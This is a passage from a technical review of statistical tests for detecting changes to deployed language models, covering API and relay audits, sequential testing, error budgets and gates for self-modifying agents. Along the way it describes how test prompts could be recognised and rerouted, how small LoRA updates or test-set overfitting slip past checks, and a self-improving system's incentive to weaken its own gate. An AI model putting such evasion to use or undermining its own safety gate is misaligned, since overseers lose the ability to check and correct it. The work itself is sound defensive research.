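At a low temperature, the model almost always chooses the token with the highest score, so on most prompts a small shift in the scores makes no visible difference. When the top tokens are tied, the same shift determines which one the model chooses. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test grows without limit for almost every direction of change in the weights if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if they are not.

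Border inputs are prompts for which the model's most likely output tokens are tied. Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small variations between calls produce them. To find border inputs, the tester sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. With 1,000 candidate prompts, this method found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. The tester has to repeat the search for each model, because one model's border inputs are no more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for another.

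The test stores 50 reference responses to each of five border inputs and later collects three new responses to each, or 15 tokens in all. It measures the total variation distance between the old and new responses, averaged over the five inputs. If two tokens are equally likely on each input, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row on a quarter of the inputs on average. Flagging the model when this happens on at least four of the five inputs gives a false alarm rate of 1.6%, and an update that breaks all five ties is always detected.

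On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the border-input test reached an AUC of 0.9. The next-best text-only test reached 0.61 at the same cost. Testing one endpoint hourly for a year costs about $2.20 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The earlier paper gives $0.14 a year for log-probability tracking, but that figure works out to one request an hour, while the border-input test sends 15. A complete log-probability test takes ten new tokens and a complete border-input test takes 15, so the difference in cost is small.

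Over 23 days, the border-input test found lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them. The provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

### Auditing resold access

Many customers buy access through a relay, a reseller that passes their requests to other companies' models. A dishonest relay can save money by answering with a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this with five prompts that each ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models asked to choose at random have strong preferences, which differ between models. The short list keeps the number of possible outputs small, so ordinary statistics for counts work well.

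The tester needs text from the relay and from an endpoint known to serve the real model. For each of five prompts, a chi-squared test compares 50 responses from the relay with 1,000 stored ones. The Cauchy combination test then merges the five p-values by averaging tan(π(½ − p)). A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while a p-value of 0.001 adds about 318. One p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 therefore combine to about 0.005, so a clear difference on one prompt is enough even if the other four show none.

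Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 recent models with another. They report detailed success rates for four advertised models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. With 250 requests and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the test decided correctly more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four. Each of these rates is an average over 15 replacements and one honest case, so it implies an average power above 99% but would allow a false alarm rate of up to 8%. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048 once the tester has collected the 5,000 reference responses.

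A relay could also replace the model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this case that uses ordinary user prompts, which a dishonest provider cannot easily recognise as a test. The tester collects one response to each of 100 prompts from the API and generates 100 responses to each prompt with a local copy of the advertised model. The test scores every response by how high its tokens rank among the local model's predictions. If the two models are the same, the API's response to a prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the 100 local ones. The test checks whether the API responses' positions across the 100 prompts are evenly spread.

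Zhu and colleagues measured their test's average power as the share of replaced requests rose from 0% to 100%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The average power was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit versions of three models, and Model Equality Testing did worse on all three. For the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, their test's average power was 4.9%, no better than chance.

### Why the power figures cannot be ranked

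The table lists the tests and their main results. It includes one further test, from *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which also checks for partial replacement but allows for harmless differences between providers.

| Test | Access needed | Statistic | Output from the tested model | Changes tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text, reference samples | MMD with Hamming kernel | 250 responses of up to 50 tokens | Quantisation, watermark | Median power 77.4% at 5% false alarms |
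| Zhu and colleagues | Text, reference weights | Evenness of ranks | 100 responses of up to 30 tokens | 4-bit version for 0–100% of requests | Average power 39–64% at 5% |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | Log probabilities | Difference in mean log probability | 10 single tokens | TinyChange, five models | AUC 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, border inputs | Text at temperature 0 | Average total variation distance | 15 single tokens | TinyChange, nine models | AUC 0.90 |
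| Miao and colleagues | Text, trusted endpoint | Combined chi-squared tests | 250 short answers | Another model for all requests | Power above 99% at a nominal 5% |
| Mei and colleagues | Text, reference weights | Number of atypical responses | 200 responses of up to 30 or 400 tokens | Main substitute for 10% of requests | Power 33–100%, false alarms at most 7% |

The relay audit has the best result in the last column, but it was tested on the replacement of a whole model, which is a far larger change than one step of fine-tuning. Nobody has run it on TinyChange. The results of Model Equality Testing varied widely with the set of changes. Its median power was 77.4% against quantisation and watermarks, its average AUC was 0.670 on TinyChange, and its power was zero in the experiments of Mei and colleagues. Ranking two tests requires results on the same changes, with the same models, budget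 and false alarm rate.

The choice of test therefore depends mainly on the tester's access and on which change the tester is worried about. Log-probability tracking is cheap and sensitive, so it suits routine monitoring of an API that returns log probabilities. The border-input test can replace it where the API returns only text, and the relay audit suits a customer who suspects a complete swap. If the provider may be dishonest, a fixed set of odd prompts is risky, because the provider could recognise a prompt such as "x" and route it to the genuine model. The tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues use natural prompts, so they are safer against such rerouting, but they require the weights of the advertised model.

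### Harmless changes that raise an alarm

All these tests look for a change in the model's outputs, and many changes have nothing to do with safety. When Zhu and colleagues audited a Mistral model on one commercial API, Model Equality Testing flagged it every time because each response was missing a space at the start. With the space restored, the test flagged the model 21% of the time. When the same model ran on a different type of graphics processor, the test flagged it about 14% of the time, compared with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

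Log-probability tracking has the same problem. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish a new model from new server software, but argue that users should know about either. This argument is reasonable for a researcher who wants reproducible results, but less helpful for a regulator concerned with harm.

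Miao and colleagues measured how harmless changes affect their test by altering the instructions or sampling settings without replacing the genuine model. The test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to every request). It flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits under moderate changes, such as a request for lowercase answers.

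A tester can allow for such variation by widening the definition of "unchanged". Mei and colleagues first adjust for the overall temperature of a batch and then count the responses to which the advertised model would assign very low probability. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of honest batches exceed it under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations. On 26 real endpoints they classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When they left out configurations that penalise repeated words, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time in one setting.

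The wider definition reduces power. When adapted to allow the same harmless variation, Model Equality Testing and the test by Zhu and colleagues used 200 API responses and never detected a substitute model that received 10% of requests. The test by Mei and colleagues detected its main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time. But in a setting with long responses, it detected one earlier release of the advertised model at most 7% of the time, even when that release received a quarter of requests and the tester collected 400 responses.

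### Harmful changes that raise none

Some harmful changes are large enough to detect easily. Zhu and colleagues added hidden instructions that make a model ignore its safety training, and their test had an average power of at least 86% across all shares of affected requests. The test also detected fine-tuning on harmful question-and-answer data within the first pass through 500 examples. But it detected fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, just as early, so detection alone did not show whether the fine-tuning was harmful.

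Knowing what caused a change is not enough to tell whether it is safe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites earlier research showing that fine-tuning on harmless data such as Alpaca can weaken a model's safety training. The paper also studies safety monitors that read a model's internal activations and flag an input when its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Ordinary updates changed how often such a monitor flagged harmless inputs but hardly changed its ability to separate them from harmful ones. An update can therefore disrupt a safety monitor even if the model's own responses are no worse.

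A change is easier to detect the further it moves the model's outputs on the test prompts, which has little to do with how much harm it does. On TinyChange, every test had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for their harmful fine-tuning and detected it early, but their learning rate was 100 times as high as TinyChange's. A more patient attacker could use a lower learning rate, although nobody has shown how much harm such a small change could do.

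Harm confined to a few requests is even harder to detect. Suppose a routing fault sends 1% of the assistant's traffic to an old, unsafe version. A border-input test of 15 tokens has a 14% chance of including at least one from the old version. A relay audit of 250 requests would include two or three on average, too few to stand out. If the harm depends on the subject of the request, the test may miss it altogether. In experiments with edited models, Usama and Qadir found that an update could look local on average while completely changing the model's decisions on one group of inputs.

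### From "changed" to "unsafe"

The size of a change is a poor measure of harm. Gao and colleagues found that MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming tasks. The relation could well be weaker for safety, because a large change in style may not affect harm rates.

A test can target changes more closely related to safety. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two versions of a model choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a human. A difference may be an improvement, but it identifies a request that people should inspect. The measure misses cases where both versions answer but only the new answer is harmful. The audit by Richter and colleagues could detect those cases because it scores the responses themselves.

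*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) examines a model's activations instead of its responses. Safety training leaves a direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a weaker separation suggests that someone has removed the training. Across 14 models, the strength of the separation was only moderately correlated with how often the model complied with 20 kinds of harmful request. The method also failed on some kinds of modification, and it requires access to the model's weights. It could help decide which models to examine first, but it could not replace the laboratory's judged responses.

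*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends disregarding a negative result if the test has less than 80% power against the smallest change that matters. The 80% cut-off is a convention, but a negative result from a low-power test is indeed weak evidence. At a 5% false alarm rate, a negative result divides the odds that such a change occurred by almost five if the test has 80% power, but by only 1.2 if it has 20% power. None of these papers reports power against a stated rise in harmful responses, such as the laboratory's rise from 2% to 3%, so a negative result from their tests cannot replace a safety evaluation.

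Change-detection tests are best used to decide when to repeat a safety evaluation. Chauvin and colleagues found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year with log-probability tracking. At that rate, a regulator watching 189 endpoints would get about 160 alarms a year. Judging 3,000 responses after each alarm would mean roughly 490,000 judgements a year, compared with 29 million for a weekly evaluation of every endpoint. The regulator would still need to run occasional evaluations without an alarm, to catch harmful changes too small or too localised to trigger one.

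## Stopping early and testing a series of modifications

So far, the laboratory has fixed the number of responses before looking at any of them, which can waste money. If 40 of the first 300 responses are unacceptable, the laboratory can reject the update without the other 2,700. But it cannot simply repeat its usual test as responses come in.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose the laboratory collects ten batches of 300 responses. After each batch it tests everything collected so far at a false alarm rate of 5%, and it stops at the first flag. This procedure flags an unchanged model in about 17% of runs, by the normal approximation. The share of unacceptable responses fluctuates as the data come in, and the laboratory stops at the first high reading even if more data would have brought the share back down. With no limit on the number of checks, the laboratory would eventually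 flag every unchanged model.

Richter and colleagues tested for this effect in real models. They applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, after every 25 samples up to 4,000. With the models unchanged, it raised false alarms in two of 24 runs for each of two models and in none for a third. Their own test, which allows for repeated checks, raised one false alarm across all three models. The experiment is too small to show much, because a test whose false alarm rate really is 5% would flag two or more of 24 runs about a third of the time. The mathematical argument is a better reason to avoid repeated checks.

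### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test designed to be checked after every observation. A laboratory using it recalculates the likelihood ratio after each response, flags the update if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and passes the update if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Here α is the false alarm rate and β is the miss rate. If both are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

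The expected sample size follows from how fast the logarithm of the ratio moves. If the new rate is 3%, the logarithm rises by D(Q‖P) per response on average, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it has to climb to about ln(1/α). When misses are rare, the expected number of responses is therefore roughly

ln(1/α) / D(Q‖P).

For an unchanged model, a sequential test needs roughly ln(1/β)/D(P‖Q) responses on average. With both error rates set at 5%, Wald's fuller formula gives averages of about 1,200 responses for the 3% model and 1,360 for the 2% model, compared with 2,610 for the best fixed-sample test.

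These figures are averages. With either model, roughly one run in 20 is still undecided after 3,000 responses, and with a model whose rate is near 2.5%, about one in five is. A laboratory with a fixed budget therefore needs a default decision for runs that are undecided when the budget runs out.

### Testing by betting

Wald's test requires the laboratory to specify the new rate in advance. In testing by betting, which is more flexible, the tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each response at odds that would be fair if the model had not changed. The tester can change the bets at any time, as long as they place each bet before the response arrives.

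Suppose the laboratory has a set of difficult prompts on which the reference model gives unacceptable responses 10% of the time, and it bets that the new rate is 40%. An unacceptable response multiplies its wealth by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and an acceptable one by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The bet is fair for an unchanged model, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1.

| Response | Verdict | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
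| 1 | Acceptable | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Unacceptable | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Acceptable | 2/3 | 1.78 |
| 4 | Unacceptable | 4 | 7.11 |
| 5 | Unacceptable | 4 | 28.4 |

With α = 5%, the tester flags the model when the wealth reaches 1/α = 20, which here happens at the fifth response. This rule keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% no matter how long the test runs. If more than 5% of runs with an unchanged model reached 20, a bettor who always stopped there would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is Ville's inequality.

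An e-process is a running measure of evidence that behaves like this wealth. It is never negative, and for an unchanged model its average value when the tester stops is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule. The likelihood ratio is the simplest example. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes for audits in which the auditor chooses each input after seeing the earlier results.

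A poor bet never breaks the false alarm guarantee, but it can leave the test with almost no power. If the true rate on the difficult prompts has risen to 20%, the bet on 40% loses about 5% of its wealth per response in the long run and will probably never flag the model. A bet on 20% would gain about 4.5% per response, and its wealth would reach 20 after roughly 70 responses. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the growth rate of the logarithm of the evidence, which a bettor achieves by guessing the new distribution correctly. A practical test therefore has to use the data to set its bets.

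### The behavioural shift audit

The audit by Richter and colleagues uses a small neural network, φ, to place the bets. It works in these steps:

1. Send a prompt to both models and score the two responses.
2. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(reference score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε), where φ always lies between −½ and ½.
3. Flag a change if the wealth has reached 1/α.
4. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue with the next prompt.

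The network must not train on a score before betting on it, because the bet would then depend on the outcome. The tolerance ε limits the distance between the two models' scores, defined as the largest average gap in φ that any network of the chosen type could find between them. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator in step 2 averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε), so the wealth cannot grow on average.

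In the first experiment, the tolerance was zero. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-1.1-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe responses. They saved ten checkpoints of each model during fine-tuning and compared each checkpoint's toxicity with the original model's. With α = 5% and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the Llama3 checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer samples for more distant ones.

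To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The rate stayed below 5% over 24 runs of up to 4,000 samples. In the same test on the ten Llama3 checkpoints, one had a rate of 8% and the other nine had no false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate well below 5%.

They also tried positive tolerances on five versions of Llama3 fine-tuned for unrelated tasks. The strictest tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions every time. One version, fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, had become more toxic than a Llama3 model deliberately trained to refuse less. At two tolerances above one version's estimated distance, the test should have passed that version but flagged it in three of 24 runs. If the true false-alarm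 rate were 5%, three or more flags would occur about 12% of the time.

In a test of translation quality, the audit distinguished Llama3 from a specialised multilingual model in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. So hundreds of prompts, or fewer, can be enough to detect a large change. The laboratory's rise from 2% to 3% is much smaller. If the two models' verdicts on a prompt are independent, even the best possible bet takes an average of about 2,900 prompts, with two judgements per prompt, to detect that rise at zero tolerance.

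With a tolerance of 0.0038, the audit would practically never detect that rise. The distance is about 0.01, well above the tolerance, but the best bet adds only about 0.001 per prompt to the logarithm of the wealth, while the tolerance subtracts 0.0038. For rare behaviour, the effective tolerance can therefore be several times the stated one. The paper's appendix states that some bet gains whenever the distance exceeds the tolerance, but this relies on a result that holds only at zero tolerance.

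Choosing the tolerance is difficult. The estimated distance kept rising as the researchers trained the network on more data, so the same two models can fall within a tolerance or beyond it depending on how the tester estimates the distance. A laboratory that judges safety by the rate of unacceptable responses would do better to bet on that rate directly.

### An error budget for a series

A laboratory that updates its assistant weekly has to decide each week whether to accept a modification. If it tests 100 unsafe modifications, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, it has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one.

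The usual remedy is to fix a total miss budget B and give each of N modifications a share of B/N. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe modification is at most B. Putting B/N into the zero-failure formula for rare behaviour gives

ln(N/B) / ε

clean responses per modification, where ε is now the rate that counts as unsafe. The table uses B = 5% and ε = 0.1%.

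| Modifications | Clean responses for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 5,300 | 53,000 |
| 100 | 7,600 | 760,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,900 | 9.9 million |

A series a hundred times longer requires only about two and a half times as many responses per decision, but the stricter test also rejects more good models. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 responses gets through 3,000 responses without a failure 74% of the time, but through 7,600 only 47% of the time. If the laboratory can test only 3,000 responses per modification and wants the 5% budget to cover 100 modifications, it can rule out only failure rates above about 0.25%.

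A laboratory that does not know N can give each test a smaller share of B than the one before. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) suggests B/(k(k + 1)) for the kth test, so the shares never add up to more than B, however long the series runs. The hundredth test then needs about 12,200 clean responses. Failed and interrupted tests count too, since otherwise a developer could restart a test until it passed. Each test must keep its stated error rate given everything that happened before it, but the tests do not have to be independent.

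Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation without such a budget. A program tuned a numerical integration routine over 40 rounds and adopted any setting that scored better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it adopted at least one change that was no improvement. Some of those changes had no effect, so the share of runs with a harmful change may be lower.

A budget can also limit the proportion of acceptances that are bad, instead of the chance of making any bad acceptance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and workflows. Its gate, TRUST, also bets on each candidate and accepts it when the wealth reaches a threshold. After each acceptance, later tests use up less of the budget. After nine acceptances, for example, a test at the 5% level uses up 0.5 percentage points.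 A language model reads the history and assigns more of the budget to promising candidates.

A greedy gate accepts any candidate with a higher validation score than the current version. On three benchmarks with two language models, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were worse than the version they replaced, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also achieved better final scores than other statistical gates. Keeping the proportion of bad updates small is a sensible target when a bad update lowers accuracy by a few points. It is much less suitable when one bad update could do irreversible damage, because the proportion can stay small even if one of many accepted updates is disastrous.

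### Can sampling support a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰?

Some researchers have doubted that sampling can ever be enough for a system that modifies itself many times. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 forum post about research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, calls statistical testing unsuitable for modifications that could cause catastrophic failure, because each modification would add an independent chance of disaster. A mathematical proof adds no such chance at each step if its axioms are true.

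In a related forum exchange, one participant asked how any test could support a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per self-modification without about 10¹⁰⁰ examples. Another replied that sampling can show, with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of error, that two averages differ by at most 0.01. The two statements are compatible because the chance that a test is wrong is a different quantity from the failure rate being tested. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring an average to within 0.01 with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 1.2 million responses. About 230,000 responses without a failure rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, however, takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ responses.

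Reducing the error probability takes far fewer extra responses than ruling out lower failure rates. At ε = 0.1%, dividing the error probability by ten requires another 2,300 responses, while dividing ε by ten multiplies the whole sample by ten. A billion modifications can therefore share one error budget with about 23,700 clean responses each, but those responses still rule out only failure rates above 0.1%.

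Error probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ also mean little in practice. They assume that the test prompts come from exactly the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use, and that the judging software works. The chance that one of these assumptions is false is far larger than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and taking more samples does not reduce it. Proofs have a similar weakness, since their conclusions apply to the real system only if their axioms are true of it.

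### When modifications fit the test set

The error budget is no longer valid if developers use old test results to design new modifications. Suppose the laboratory reuses one set of 3,000 prompts, and an update with a 3% failure rate fails on 90 of them. The developer adds a rule that gives a safe standard reply to those 90 prompts. The update then has no failures on the next test, but it still fails on close to 3% of new traffic.

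Reusing prompts is a problem only when the results of earlier tests influence later modifications. If the developer had written down all 100 modifications beforehand, they could have used the same 7,600 prompts for every test, because the sum of the error probabilities does not depend on whether the tests share data.

Developers can overfit a test set even if they see only the overall scores. For example, a developer could test 1,000 randomly guessing models on 3,000 yes/no questions, reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50%, and combine all 1,000 by majority vote. The combination would score about 68% on those questions but still only 50% on new ones.

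Research on adaptive data analysis has established limits on how many questions the same n examples can reliably answer. If every answer is an exact average over those examples, about n well-chosen questions can be enough to make the answers misleading. Adding a little random noise to each answer raises the safe number of questions to the order of n². Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do substantially better in general. These results are rates without constants, so the laboratory cannot use them to calculate how many updates its 3,000 prompts can support.

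Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing new test data only after the candidate is final. Gao, Qi and Cui allow reuse and correct for it. Their gate samples from a fixed pool of tasks each round, and it raises the passing threshold as the next task becomes more likely to be one it has used before. The guarantee holds only if reuse inflates the scores by no more than a limit the user has chosen. For a safety decision, fresh prompts from recent traffic are the safer choice, even though 100 updates then require the full 760,000 judgements.

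### When small tolerated losses add up

If each version is compared only with the one before, small increases in risk can add up, even when every test uses fresh data. Suppose the laboratory accepts any update that raises the rate of unacceptable responses by at most 0.2 percentage points. Ten updates that each raise the rate by the full 0.2 points would take it from 2% to 4%, even though the laboratory applied its rule correctly every time.

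Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which occurs when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the latest approved one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied it for diagnostic software, after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers release some updates without a new review. In the paper's simulations, an update was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and reduced neither by more than 0.05.

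In one simulation, the proposed updates alternated between lowering sensitivity by 0.025 while raising specificity by 0.0125, and doing the reverse. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive updates together lowered both measures. A policy that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version approved about nine updates on average, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719.

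Comparing every proposal with the original version prevented most of this decline, but it can let improved versions get worse again. In a second simulation, the proposals first improved steadily and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Sensitivity started at 0.697 and ended at 0.749 when the original was the only reference, compared with 0.801 when the reference was the latest version.

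Feng, Emerson and Simon's remedy is to compare each proposal with every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and to stop at the first failure. Each comparison can use the full error rate allotted to the proposal, because a bad proposal can be approved only if the test makes a mistake at the first version that the proposal is not an acceptable replacement for. This policy did well in both simulations, ending with a sensitivity of 0.778 in the first and 0.799 in the second. But it was slower to approve good updates, so when the proposals improved quickly, its average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753, compared with 0.771 for the policy that used only the latest version.

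The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, which was 15 steps long in the simulations. An unlimited window would eventually leave too little of the error budget to approve anything. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy running in between.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which may not hold if the patients change. In the 2019 simulations, when the ranking of the versions kept changing over time, the careful policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for keeping the original software.

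The laboratory can prevent unlimited drift more simply by using a fixed limit, such as its 3%. Updates can still use up the margin between 2% and 3%, but they can't go further without a wrong decision. TRUST has no fixed limit. It compares each candidate with the current version, and its guarantee doesn't cover losses below the chosen tolerance, so small losses can add up.

### The Two-Gate rule

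Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a rule that deals with both reuse and drift. It is for a system that changes its own learning process, for example by switching to a more flexible kind of model. An edit has to pass two gates:

- **Validation margin:** the new model's error on a validation set must be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here τ is the real improvement required, and ε_V is the largest error in measurement that the rule allows for.
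- **Capacity cap:** the new model must belong to a family of models, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

They measure the capacity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible yes/no combination. For a family that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial, the VC dimension is the polynomial's degree plus one. A polynomial of degree 19 can therefore match any labels on 20 different points, so a perfect fit to those points is no evidence that it has learned anything. A system that keeps raising the degree can always improve its fit to the data it has.

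The cap makes it possible to choose ε_V so that, with high probability, every model in the family has a validation error within ε_V of its true error. This holds however the system used earlier results to choose its next edit, as long as the edited model stays within the family. If an edit passes, the new model's true error is at most its validation error plus ε_V. That sum is at least ε_V + τ below the old model's validation error, which is at most ε_V above the old model's true error. The new model's true error is therefore at least τ below the old model's.

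Every accepted edit is therefore a real improvement, so small losses cannot accumulate. The number of accepted edits is at most the total possible improvement divided by τ. The final model's true error is also guaranteed to be close to the lowest in its own class if the amount of training data is large compared with K.

The price is a very large validation set. The margin of error is of the order of

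ε_V ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ_V)) / n),

where n is the size of the validation set and δ_V is the probability that the set is misleading. Taking the unstated constant as 1, with 3,000 responses, δ_V = 5% and a capacity of only 1, the required improvement is more than seven percentage points. The assistant's rate of unacceptable responses is only 2%, so the gate would reject every update. Reducing 2ε_V to one percentage point takes about 40,000 × (K + 3) responses. For neural networks, K is usually at least of the order of the number of weights, so even a small network with a million weights would need about 40 billion.

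The rule is therefore more practical for a system that chooses among a few simple designs than for one that retrains a language model. It would also need changes to serve as a safety gate, because if the error it measures is the rate of unacceptable responses, it rejects an update that adds a useful skill without affecting safety.

The guarantees also assume that all data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that nobody adjusts the family or the thresholds after seeing the validation results. Capping the capacity of each new design separately is not enough, because many simple designs can together form a family of unlimited capacity. The system must also be unable to weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a system rewarded for passing edits may have a reason to weaken it, and that a second gate over the first would need protection too, but they do not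 solve this regress. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget outside the part of the system that can change, and require a separate justification for any change to them.

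## Training a gate on labelled modifications

The gates described so far test each modification directly, which takes hundreds or thousands of judged responses. A laboratory with records of earlier updates could instead train a classifier on labelled modifications, the kind of gate Scrivens studies. Its features might include how far an update moved the weights and the new model's scores on a few quick benchmarks.

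Whether this saves anything depends on how many labels the gate needs. At 3,000 judged responses per label, 500 labels cost 1.5 million judgements.

### How flexible the gate is

The number of labels needed generally grows with the gate's VC dimension, which is the measure of capacity used in the Two-Gate rule. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

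Suppose a gate represents each modification by two features and uses a straight line to separate the ones it accepts from the ones it rejects. A line can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways. But no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair, and every other set of four points also has a division that no line can make. The VC dimension is therefore 3. With ten features it is 11, and for a gate that accepts everything above a threshold on a single score it is 1.

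### Scrivens's sample complexity barrier

Scrivens argues that a system that keeps modifying itself will run out of labels for its gate. The argument is meant to stand apart from the impossibility theorem about unlimited data, so that a gate that somehow escaped the theorem would still fail. It goes as follows:

1. The risk schedule allows a false acceptance rate of c/n^p at step n, with p above 1 so that the total risk stays finite.
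2. By a standard guarantee, the true error rate of a classifier trained on m labels is, with high probability, at most about √(d/m) above its error rate on those labels. Here d is the VC dimension, and the expression leaves out logarithmic factors.
3. Setting this gap to half of c/n^p and solving for m gives a requirement of the order of d·n^(2p)/c² labels.
4. The system gains k new labels per step, so it has about kn by step n. The requirement overtakes the supply near step (c²k/d)^(1/(2p−1)).

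If p = 2, c = 1, d = 11 and k = 500, the schedule allows a false acceptance rate of 11% at step 3. Up to constant factors, this formula then requires 891 labels, and the system has 1,500. At step 4 the formula requires 2,816 labels, but the system has only 2,000.

Scrivens writes in the main text that the required training sets grow exponentially, but the formula is polynomial. With p = 2, doubling the number of steps multiplies the requirement by 16, whereas exponential growth would multiply it by a fixed factor at every step. This slip does not affect the predicted point of failure, which Scrivens calculates from the polynomial.

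Scrivens also simulated a logistic regression gate with a VC dimension of 11 and five new labels per step. The averages for safe and unsafe modifications were half a standard deviation apart. The gate had too few labels at all 200 steps, and its false acceptance rates added up to 41.17, which Scrivens describes as divergence.

The simulation is weak evidence for the barrier. With five labels per step and no initial stock, the formula requires more labels than the system has from the first step onward, for any c below about 1.5. The shortage at all 200 steps therefore follows from the settings. A sum over 200 steps also cannot show divergence, and the total of 41.17 corresponds to an average false acceptance rate of 21%. If the features follow bell curves and the two kinds of modification are equally common, the classifier with the fewest errors accepts 40% of unsafe modifications. Its false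 acceptance rates would add up to 80 over 200 steps, even with unlimited labels. The simulated total could therefore come entirely from the overlap between safe and unsafe modifications and the gate's choice of threshold.

### An upper bound read as a lower bound

The requirement in step 3 does not follow from step 2, because the guarantee shows only how many labels are enough. The proposition is false as stated, since it requires only a low false acceptance rate. A gate that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero at every step and needs no labels. A correct version would also have to require the gate to accept some safe modifications.

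The formula can also greatly overestimate how many labels a useful gate needs. Suppose every safe modification scores higher than every unsafe one, and the gate accepts modifications that score above a threshold. For a false acceptance rate of 1%, the formula gives about 10,000 labels. But the gate could use the highest score among its unsafe training examples as the threshold. It would then accept every safe modification, and its false acceptance rate would exceed 1% only if none of those examples came from the top 1% of unsafe scores. With 299 unsafe examples, the chance of that is below 5%.

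The proof also uses the overall error rate in place of the false acceptance rate. If one modification in ten is unsafe, a gate with an overall error rate of 1% could accept 10% of the unsafe ones.

### What the classical lower bounds establish

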